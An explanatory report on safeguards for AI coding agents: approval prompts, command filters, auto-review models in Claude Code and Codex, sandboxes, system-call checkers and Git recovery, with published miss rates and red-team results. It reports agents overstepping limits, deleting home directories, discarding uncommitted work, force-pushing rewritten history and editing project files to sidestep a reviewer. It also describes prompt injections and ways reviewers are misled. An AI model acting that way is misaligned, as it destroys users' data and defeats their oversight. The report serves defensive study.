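The study has weaknesses. Anthropic ran it and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans. The testers had none of their own files at stake and may have wanted to finish quickly, so they had less reason to stop than a programmer who sees a command aimed at their own home directory. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like part of the task. The 13.6% is probably low for people working on their own machines, and the 89% is probably high for auto mode in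 ordinary use.

Still, the gap is wide enough that these weaknesses probably do not reverse the result for a typical user. The study provides much weaker evidence about someone who stops to examine one important command.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own permission mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

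### What the text of a command leaves out

Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program `make` looks up what `clean` does in the project's Makefile. The approval prompt is the same whether `clean` deletes only the `build` folder or deletes the source code and the Git history.

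Long commands cause a different problem. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt from a task that only involved replacing one word in a file. The user had to approve a small shell script that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched for the result. The user could also choose not to be asked again about commands that begin with `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Choosing that option would approve many future edits along with this one.

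*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which gives users less information than a preview of changes or a plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. This would help a tired user focus on the prompts where a mistake would be permanent.

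Command filters have the same weakness. A filter compares the text of a command with a list of patterns, then allows the command, refuses it or asks the user. Filters are fast, predictable and not subject to fatigue. Most harnesses include one, but the number of default rules varies greatly. Zhong and colleagues count about 150 in Claude Code, 122 in VS Code Copilot, 120 in Codex, 75 in Gemini CLI and 10 in OpenCode. Cursor has none.

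More rules can't fully solve the problem. Many different commands can delete a file, so a rule against one leaves the others available. A permitted command such as `make clean` can also do very different things depending on its options and the files around it.

Some filters make exceptions to a user's allow rules for especially dangerous cases. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a rule allowing a command does not cover deleting critical folders if the harness recognises the attempt.

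Users often weaken the filters themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to allow certain shell commands. Of the users it counted, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

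*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with protections turned off.

Strict rules can also backfire when users turn them off to get a task done. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

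### How auto mode reviews an action

Because an automatic reviewer is a second model, it can take the user's request into account, which a filter cannot. Its attention also does not fade over a long session.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how auto mode worked at launch:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead without review. So do actions that match a narrow rule of the user's, such as one that allows a code formatter. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows all Python commands, because they would let dangerous commands skip the reviewer.
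2. Edits that the agent makes to project files with its built-in tools also skip review. Anthropic's reasoning is that the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In the first stage, the reviewer answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
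4. If the first stage objects, the reviewer looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic pays for this slower check only occasionally.
5. The harness runs the action, or refuses it and gives the agent the reason.

The reviewer's instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. According to Anthropic, the reviewer by default trusts only the working directory and the remote repositories that the project already uses.

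The instructions also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (lines of development) in a Git project. Claude found matching branches on the remote server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this because the deletion would be irreversible and the user might have meant only the branches on their own machine.

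### Why the reviewer does not read the agent's explanations

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages because the agent might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

Anthropic also withholds tool output from the reviewer, since prompt injections usually appear there. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation". The reviewer never reads that file, but it can still detect that the agent is about to send passwords to a site the user did not mention. A separate check scans tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection.

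The reviewer does not see the agent's messages or the tool output, so if the agent tries to cancel a job called `abc123` that the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic tried including the messages and output, but the reviewer then did worse at recognising overreach. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

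The session normally continues after a refusal. The harness tells the agent to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a script started the agent and there is therefore nobody to ask, the harness stops the agent.

A project's settings files cannot switch the user into auto mode or full-access mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Without this restriction, a hostile repository could turn off approval prompts as soon as the user opened it.

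### What auto mode misses

Anthropic published error rates from three tests in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked. Without the second stage, auto mode would refuse about one harmless action in 12.

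The 17% figure comes from about nine misses among 52 cases, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project), and Claude might then overwrite the shared history of that work. The reviewer could treat the request as permission, although the user hadn't mentioned overwriting history.

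Apollo Research, an outside organization, later tested auto mode in a two-week pilot by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that got through, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then retested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

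The fall on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was shown. The 7% does not replace the 17%, because Apollo's cases were artificial attacks and the 52 earlier cases were real mistakes. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists deciding what counts as a user's authorisation as one of the difficulties that makers of such reviewers still face.

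Auto mode did far worse in a test focused on this difficulty. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and placed similar jobs that the user had not authorised the agent to touch next to the right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 (81%).

Of those 115 actions, 51 never reached the reviewer. When the agent could not find the usual program for cancelling a job or deleting stored data, it often instead edited the project file that listed the jobs or data. Auto mode treats such an edit like any other change to the project. Version control can help a user restore source code, but it helps less if another program acts on the edited list before anyone looks at it.

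The reviewer also allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it did examine. It was more likely to block commands with many targets than a command with one wrong target. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests, so their 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17%. The difference shows how much the miss rate depends on how clearly the user has said what the agent may touch.

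### Reviewers that see the effects

Most automatic reviewers read text, so a command like `make clean` can mislead them, just as it can mislead people. Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which a user asked an agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool. Some of the reviewers they compared were open models that developers can add to their own harnesses.

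| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (open model) | 67.6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (open model) | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper, the researchers' own system, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and records its effects. A reviewer model then receives a short report of those effects and decides whether to keep them. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the dangerous tasks' harmless counterparts because it could not tell the two apart.

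The result for auto mode does not measure Anthropic's normal product, because Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. They also designed the tasks around the problem that Caper addresses. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the gap was smaller, with harm in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode, 6.7% under Caper and 19.7% with no reviewer.

By August 2026, according to Anthropic, auto mode's reviewer received the current state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, which shows whether there is any work to lose. This covers certain Git commands, not hidden effects in general.

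### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026 but uses it less often. Codex runs ordinary commands in a sandbox, and only a request to go beyond the sandbox's limits reaches the reviewer. In a snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's internal use, 10,000 actions turned out as follows:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven.
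- After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. It stopped to ask the user after the other three.

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of three.

OpenAI also made a different choice about what the reviewer may read. *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also inspect files, but rarely does. The extra context can show, for example, where the agent found a job's name, but it also lets hostile text or the agent's own excuses reach the reviewer. OpenAI's testers found cases in which they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

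At launch, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or send data out. When OpenAI added attacks that deleted or altered data, the refusal rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues write that most of the additional misses were not serious, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision to allow them.

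Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

The automatic reviewer's main gap is that it does not check commands that stay inside the sandbox, so an agent can delete the wrong source files in its own project without review. The reviewer also does nothing in full-access mode, where OpenAI found that most of the July 2026 home-directory deletions had occurred.

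### A year of commands with a reviewer

A reviewer lowers the chance that a harmful command runs. If it catches a share c of harmful commands, the exposure formula from the comparison with installers becomes:

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n

The table uses the same invented figures as before, 75,000 commands a year with a one in 100,000 chance of harm from each.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful commands caught | Chance that at least one runs in a year |
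|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 51% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 48% |
| Auto mode, deliberately ambiguous requests | 19% | 46% |
| Auto mode, real overreach (March 2026) | 83% | 12% |
| Auto mode, testers' commands | 89% | 8% |
| Codex auto-review, artificial overreach | 90.3% | 7% |
| Auto mode, Apollo's attacks after strengthening | 93% | 5% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the products. The Codex row also assumes that every harmful command triggers a request to leave the sandbox. Only the rows for all testers and for auto mode on the testers' commands are directly comparable. In that comparison, auto mode cuts the yearly chance from 48% to 8%.

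The real benefit could be smaller for two reasons. A reviewer that misreads a vague request may misread it every time the user makes it, so its misses may fall repeatedly on the same people. An agent can also try again after a refusal. If a reviewer misses 17% of dangerous attempts and the agent makes three independent attempts, there is a 43% chance that at least one gets through. Real attempts are not independent, and the harness instructs the agent not to work around a block, but the risk from retries is still a good reason to stop the agent after a few refusals.

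Blocking 0.4% of 75,000 harmless commands a year would mean about 300 false alarms, or a little more than one per working day. That is tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do the task. Asking the user to approve every command would mean about 300 prompts per working day.

### Automatic review or careful human review

The case for automatic review is strong for routine work. The realistic alternative is a person who approves almost everything or turns the prompts off. Auto mode did better than the average person in Anthropic's study. It also did well in Trajectory Labs' prompt injection tests, though Claude models did almost as well without it.

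In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reads each command carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. No study described here measured how many dangerous commands a careful expert catches when there are only a few to check, and the testers' 13.6% is a poor estimate of that rate.

A user also knows what they meant, which a reviewer can only infer. Auto mode's most common error in Anthropic's test was assuming more permission than a vague request gave. If they noticed the approval prompt, the person who wrote "clean up the PR" would know at once whether they had meant to overwrite its history.

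Fewer prompts should make the important ones easier to notice, but only if the harness prompts for the right actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated payment-agent users who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Under a policy of asking only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions that the policy allowed without asking accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points.

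Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving every step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. This approach can work well while the user is watching, but a fast deletion may finish before they can stop it.

Careful review of a high-stakes command takes more than reading the approval prompt. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to update a database with `make migrate`. The agent ran that command, auto mode allowed it, and it deleted three tables. A person who only compared the command with the request would have approved it too. A careful reviewer would have opened the Makefile and the script it runs, or at least checked that a recent backup existed.

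A user who wants to keep a step such as a migration for themselves can forbid the agent to run it. According to Anthropic, a deny rule in Claude Code applies in every mode, including full-access mode. But the rule only filters commands, so the agent may still be able to start the migration another way.

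## Sandboxes and system-call checks

A command filter checks the text of a command, so an agent blocked from running one command may get the same result with another. A sandbox acts later, when the running program asks the operating system to do something, so it makes no difference how the agent wrote the command.

### How the operating system refuses a deletion

A program must make a system call to delete a file. A system call is a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file, delete it or connect to another computer. `rm`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove` look different as text, but they all use the same few system calls to delete files. Overwriting a file also requires a system call, because the program must first open the file for writing.

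The kernel normally checks only whether the user may do what the program asks. A sandbox adds a second check to a process and to every process it starts. If a sandboxed shell starts `make`, and `make` starts a Python script that tries to delete Alice's photos, the script has the same limits as the shell, and the call fails with an error such as "Operation not permitted". Anthropic points out that this works even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

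### Sandboxing tools on macOS, Linux and Windows

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile listing what a command may read, write and connect to, then starts the command under that profile.

Linux offers several tools, which harnesses combine:

- **Landlock** limits which paths a process can read or write and, on newer kernels, which network ports it can use. Zhong and colleagues note that a running process can tighten its Landlock limits but never loosen them, so a command that needs more access has to start again.
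- **seccomp** filters system calls by type. It can refuse a call or hand it to a supervising program for a decision. The filter cannot read file paths, so it cannot by itself allow deletions in one folder and refuse them in another.
- **Bubblewrap** gives a command its own view of the disk, for example with the project writable and everything else read-only. It can also cut the command off from the network. The view is fixed when the command starts.

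According to Wiesen, who built the Codex sandbox for Windows, Windows had nothing that suited a coding agent. AppContainer, Windows' own sandbox for apps, is designed for programs whose needs are known in advance. Windows Sandbox opens a disposable desktop without the user's project or tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it. Windows can also label files by trust level, but marking a project as low-trust would let every low-trust program on the machine write to it.

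On Windows, Codex creates two extra accounts and runs commands under one of them. A write succeeds only if both the account and a special sandbox identity have write permission for that folder. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from one of the accounts. An earlier version only pointed programs to a dead proxy address, which they could ignore. The current design needs an administrator's approval during set-up, and changing file permissions across a large project can be slow.

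### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives programs their own files, processes and network settings, but runs them on the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine also has its own kernel, so a program that breaks into that kernel still has to escape the virtual machine to reach the host.

Both can contain the whole agent. This matters for Claude Code because its built-in sandbox doesn't cover its file tools, hooks or local MCP servers. Anthropic also offers a separate program, still a research preview, that runs the entire Claude Code process inside Seatbelt or Bubblewrap.

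| Tool | What it separates | Start-up time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | File access, network connections and control of other apps | Not measured here | Some developer tools fail under it |
| Bubblewrap | The view of the disk and, if wanted, the network | About 30 ms | The view cannot change while the command runs |
| Container (Docker) | Files, processes and network, but not the kernel | About 300 ms | Someone has to build and maintain an image with the right tools |
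| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | All of these and the kernel | About 100 ms | The processor must support virtualization |

The times come from a comparison by Wang and Zheng, who make a competing tool. Even the longest would add only about 90 seconds a day if an agent ran 300 commands, each in a new container. A user who keeps one container open for the whole session has this delay only once. Getting the project, tools and logins into the container is usually more work.

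### Deleting the home directory in a sandbox

Suppose Alice starts Codex in `~/shop`, a project inside her home directory, under a policy that allows writes only in the project and blocks network access. The model mistakenly treats her home directory as a temporary folder and runs `rm -rf "$HOME"`, and no other check stops the command.

1. The shell replaces `$HOME` with `/Users/alice` and starts `rm`. Both run in the sandbox.
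2. `rm` lists the contents of the home directory. The policy allows this because it restricts writing, not reading.
3. `rm` asks the kernel to delete `/Users/alice/Documents/taxes.pdf`. Alice's account may delete it, but the sandbox allows writing only in the project, so the call fails. The `-f` option stops `rm` from asking questions but doesn't override the kernel.
4. `rm` reports the error and moves on to the next file.
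5. It reaches `~/shop`, where the sandbox allows deletions, and deletes Alice's source code.

Alice keeps her documents, photos and login keys, but loses any project work she had not saved elsewhere. If the project had been outside her home directory, she would have lost nothing. If she had started Codex in her home directory, the sandbox would have treated nearly all her files as part of the project.

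Codex makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, so Alice could restore her last commit. The agent needs permission to save a new commit, because that writes to the folder. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to only a few files inside `.git`, so the agent can commit freely, but a bad command can also destroy the history. Even with the sandbox on, Claude Code still separately checks `rm` commands that it recognises as aimed at critical folders.

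The network limit protects data stored elsewhere. A script that tried to wipe a company's database over the internet could not connect to it.

In full-access mode, the only check on the same `rm` command is the one on Alice's user ID, which passes because she is allowed to delete her own files. At the deletion rate of the junction accident, the command would delete 100,000 files in under four minutes. A sandbox like the one above would have saved most of the files in most of the July 2026 home-directory deletions.

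### What the policy leaves exposed

In OpenAI's *Permissions*, "write" access to a folder includes renaming and deleting its files. A sandbox therefore offers the least protection for the project files the agent works on most. Codex also treats `/tmp` as writable, so files that other programs keep there are at risk.

**Secrets.** By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer, including saved passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no list of files to hide, so the user has to write one. Codex doesn't restrict reading by default either.

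A command without network access can't send a secret anywhere itself, but if it prints the secret, the harness normally sends the output to the model's provider. In Claude Code, the built-in web tool also runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's list of permitted sites does not limit it.

Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com may let a command upload stolen data there. Its filter also relies on the site name that a program supplies and does not normally look inside encrypted traffic, so the program may be able to reach a different site by supplying a permitted name.

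Claude Code can reduce this risk by masking a key. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real key in requests to approved sites. A malicious script can still use the key on those sites but cannot copy it. On macOS, Claude Code can mask keys in environment variables, but it blocks access to files that contain keys instead of masking them.

A sandbox does not restrict code that later runs outside it. An agent can change a test script inside the project, and if Alice then types `npm test` in her own terminal, the script runs with all her permissions. Both harnesses block changes to some files that could cause this, including their own settings. Claude Code also protects the project's editor settings and its Git hooks, which are programs that Git runs automatically. No harness can protect every script, because the agent needs to be able to write scripts.

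### Default sandboxes in six harnesses

Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six harnesses in early 2026. The rows for Claude Code and Codex follow the companies' current documentation, except for the last column.

| Harness | Sandbox for shell commands | How it works | Built-in file tools outside the project, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (current) | Off until the user turns it on | Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap on Linux, none on native Windows | Ask the user |
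| Codex (current) | On, with no network access | Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, its own design on Windows | Ask before reading, refuse writing |
| Cursor (early 2026) | On, with offers to rerun commands outside | Landlock | Allow |
| Gemini CLI (early 2026) | Off until the user turns it on | Docker | Refuse |
| VS Code Copilot (early 2026) | Off until the user turns it on | Bubblewrap | Refuse |
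| OpenCode (early 2026) | None | None | Ask the user |

Codex has since replaced Landlock with Bubblewrap on Linux. Claude Code's sandbox remains optional, so by default Claude Code relies mainly on its automatic reviewer, while Codex relies mainly on its sandbox.

Even when the sandbox is turned on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a required Linux package is missing. A setting can prevent Claude Code from starting in that case. Users can test the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in their home directory, which should fail. Typing the command themselves is not a reliable test, because commands that users type usually run outside the sandbox.

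### Blocked builds and reruns outside the sandbox

Ordinary development tools often need access that a sandbox denies. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide describes many such conflicts with Claude Code's sandbox. Docker does not work inside it, the JavaScript test program Jest can hang, and GitHub's command-line tool may reject valid certificates on macOS. Most database programs can't connect even to an approved server, because they don't use the proxy that carries the sandbox's traffic. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors.

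When a sandbox blocks a command, harnesses commonly offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. This is convenient, but it removes every limit at once, even if the command only needed to write to one more folder. The error often doesn't show whether the sandbox was too strict or had just prevented damage. In the home-directory example, a user who assumed that the clean-up had failed for a technical reason could approve the rerun and lose all the files the sandbox had protected.

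In Claude Code, the user's permission mode determines who approves rerunning a command outside the sandbox. With manual approval, the user gets a prompt marked "unsandboxed". In auto mode, the automatic reviewer decides. If the user has turned prompts off, the command reruns without approval, so the sandbox provides little protection unless the user also disables reruns.

In manual mode, an allow rule that covers every Python command also approves rerunning those commands outside the sandbox.

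Zhong and colleagues write that repeated offers to leave the sandbox push users to disable it entirely. It is safer for a user to make a narrower exception, such as making one more folder writable, allowing one more website, or excluding a single program that cannot work in the sandbox. Even excluding one program can allow more than the user expects. If Alice excludes `docker compose`, which starts containers described in a project file, the agent can edit that file and then run the command outside the sandbox.

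For its own staff, OpenAI also lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. In auto mode, Claude Code can give one command at a time network access. The model lists the websites the command needs, the reviewer checks the list, and the access ends when the command finishes.

### Sandlock and rules that change during a task

Some conflicts arise because a task's needs change partway through. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock, a Linux sandbox, to handle such changes without restarting the work.

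Sandlock divides access decisions between the kernel and a supervising program. In the kernel, Landlock and seccomp enforce rules that are known before a command starts, such as which folders it may write to. Seccomp passes other requests to the supervisor, which can check which program is about to start or which server a program is trying to reach. For example, when `npm install` finishes and the test program starts, the supervisor can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Malicious code can disguise a program's name, so Wang and Zheng use the name only to tighten the limits.

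Sandlock can also split a job into parts with different permissions. One part might read private data without network access, while another uses the network but receives only what the first part passes on. This limits what a prompt injection can do, although a compromised part can still pass on misleading data.

On the researchers' computer, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The database server Redis ran at its normal speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of that speed in Docker. Checking network messages individually added about 35 microseconds to each exchange, which is negligible compared with the time a request to a language model takes.

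Sandlock passed all ten of the researchers' tests of its limits. For example, it blocked a file read outside the permitted folders and a connection to an unlisted server. These tests show that the rules work as written, but they don't rule out an escape by a determined attacker. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and does not protect against flaws in the kernel. Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines for running hostile code from many different users on one machine.

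### AgentBouncer and a model that checks system calls

Sandlock still needs someone to write the rules. AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel presented in November 2026, has a language model make the difficult decisions while the agent works:

1. A tool makes a system call, and the kernel holds it.
2. AgentBouncer looks for an answer among its earlier decisions in the same task and in a list of 60 standing permissions, such as running ordinary system programs.
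3. If it finds none, it gives the model the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call, and the request itself, such as deleting `/etc/gshadow`.
4. The model judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. It refuses anything unsafe. The less obvious the need, the surer it must be that the request is safe.
5. The kernel either carries out the request or returns a permission error.

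A separate proxy shows the model the address and content of web requests.

Checking every system call with a model would be too slow to be practical. An average task involved 28,167 decisions, which would have taken the model about 25 hours. Reusing stored answers left the model with only about eight decisions per task.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks, split evenly among the four routes described earlier: injected text, malicious tools, planted scripts and poisoned repositories. They also measured how many programming tasks the agent solved when nobody was attacking it.

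| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules for commands) | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| AgentSentinel (a model checks events after they happen) | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool (a model checks the text of each tool call) | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer's standing permissions without the model | 0% | 8.24% |

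The small difference in the number of tasks solved with AgentBouncer and with no protection is probably due to chance. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent in model costs to a task that otherwise took about a minute. That delay would irritate someone waiting for a small edit but would matter much less for unattended work.

Timing explains some of AgentBouncer's advantage over AgentSentinel, which kills a program after detecting something harmful. In 24 attacks, AgentSentinel stopped the program only after the full damage was done. AgentBouncer also interrupts programs less, because it blocks a single request and lets the program continue. It wrongly blocked something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result, because many programs can keep working when a request is blocked. For example, `ls` prints a user's numeric ID if it can't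 look up the name.

The last row of the table shows how badly an overly strict fixed policy can work, but the problem is smaller with ordinary sandboxes. Without the model, AgentBouncer refused the agent's attempts to write to the project, which Codex's default sandbox allows. Joos and Pradel did not test a sandbox like Codex's, so their results don't show how much AgentBouncer would add to one.

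Most of the 36 attacks that got through AgentBouncer used actions that were not clearly harmful in themselves, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. More seriously, attempts to add malicious code to `~/.bashrc`, a shell startup file, succeeded in five of 20 cases, because the model could detect that a program was trying to change the file but not what it was trying to write. Refusing every change to the file would also block legitimate ones.

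Hostile text in the user's task can also mislead AgentBouncer's model. Attacks that included such text succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for other attacks. The text was written to persuade the agent, but an attacker who knew about AgentBouncer could try to persuade its model too.

AgentBouncer would probably be less effective against accidents inside the project. Its instructions tell the model to allow access to project files, so a mistaken deletion there could look like normal work. The experiment used one simple harness, and the results might differ with Claude Code or Codex.

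### Running an installer in a disposable container

A container can also hold a one-line installer. With Docker installed, this command opens a shell in a new container:

`docker run --rm -it fedora bash`

The user then pastes the install command into that shell. The script has access to the container's files instead of the user's, so a line cut off at `rm -rf ~/` would delete the container's nearly empty home directory. A script like the altered Codecov uploader could not read the user's environment variables unless the user had passed them in. The `--rm` option deletes the container and everything the installer put there when the shell closes.

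Malware in the container can still download more code or attack other computers, because the container normally has internet access. It could also escape through a flaw in the kernel, which the container shares with the host. That is a reason to use a virtual machine for a script that the user suspects.

The protection weakens as soon as the user gives the container access to something valuable. If Alice makes her project writable inside the container, the installer or the installed program can delete it. If she gives the container access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to start and manage containers, software inside it can effectively control the host computer.

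To be useful, a coding agent needs access to the project and usually to a login for its provider. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. Anthropic nevertheless tells users who turn off approval prompts to work in a container, a virtual machine or its whole-process sandbox, because this limits the damage to whatever they put inside.

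For an ordinary program, a container's protection ends when the user installs the program on the real computer. A trial in the container may reveal that an installer deletes files or contacts a strange server, but a clean trial is weak evidence that the installer is safe. The server can send a different script the next time, and malware can stay inactive until it finds something worth stealing. A user who wants to keep the protection has to keep running the program in the container.

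## Undoing damage: staging, snapshots, version control and backups

In the home-directory example, the sandbox saved Alice's documents but not her source code, because a coding agent must be able to change the project. A system can let the command run and keep the old files until the user accepts the result, which makes errors reversible without having to prevent them all.

Restoring an old copy works only if the copy includes the damaged files and the agent can't destroy it too. Git, which most programmers use, often meets neither condition.

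### What Git can restore

Git saves a version of the project whenever someone makes a commit. It keeps these versions in a folder named `.git` inside the project. What it can restore depends on the file:

| File | What Git can restore |
|---|---|
| Committed and unchanged since | The whole file |
| Edited since the last commit | The committed version, without the later edits |
| New and never added to Git | Nothing |
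| On the project's ignore list | Nothing |
| Outside the project | Nothing |
| Any file, after the agent deletes `.git` | Only what the user had pushed to another machine |

At least a dozen of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describe an agent discarding uncommitted work, usually with a Git command. Gemini CLI ran `git clean` and `git reset --hard` without being asked and destroyed 11.5 hours of work. Claude Code destroyed two days of a user's work with the same `reset` command. Another user had set aside three days of changes with `git stash`, and Claude Code deleted them with `git stash drop`, even though the project's written rules prohibited it.

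Committing before each task prevents most of these losses. Even `git reset --hard` normally leaves earlier commits in the repository, where `git reflog` can find them.

Frequent commits don't protect files that Git ignores, because Git keeps no older versions of them. Programmers tell Git to ignore files that are large or contain passwords, such as the settings file `.env`. In one report, the agent Cline replaced a whole `.env` file with a single setting, which erased all the credentials in it.

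Git also stores the history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which the agent can delete. Claude Code once ran `rm -rf` in a project's top folder instead of its build folder, destroying `.git` and at least 76 commits that the user had not pushed. The junction accident of September 2026 also damaged the history. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the developer's breakdown. The agent's clean-up script logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were in the old copy that it was supposed to remove. The other 48,218 were in the live project, including some in `.git`. Nobody has independently confirmed these numbers.

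Pushing commits to a server such as GitHub protects them from a local deletion. But an agent that can push can also overwrite the server's copy. Two of the reports describe Claude Code force-pushing rewritten history without permission, in one case over another contributor's branch.

### Checkpoints in the harness

Some harnesses save their own copies of files. Claude Code creates a checkpoint before each user prompt. The user can type `/rewind`, pick an earlier prompt, and restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

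These checkpoints cover changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has the same limit. The home-directory deletion of December 2025 and the junction accident both came from shell commands or scripts, so rewinding would not have brought those files back. Claude Code also skips linked files and usually can't restore edits by subagents, the helper agents it starts for parts of a task. Anthropic says that checkpoints do not replace version control.

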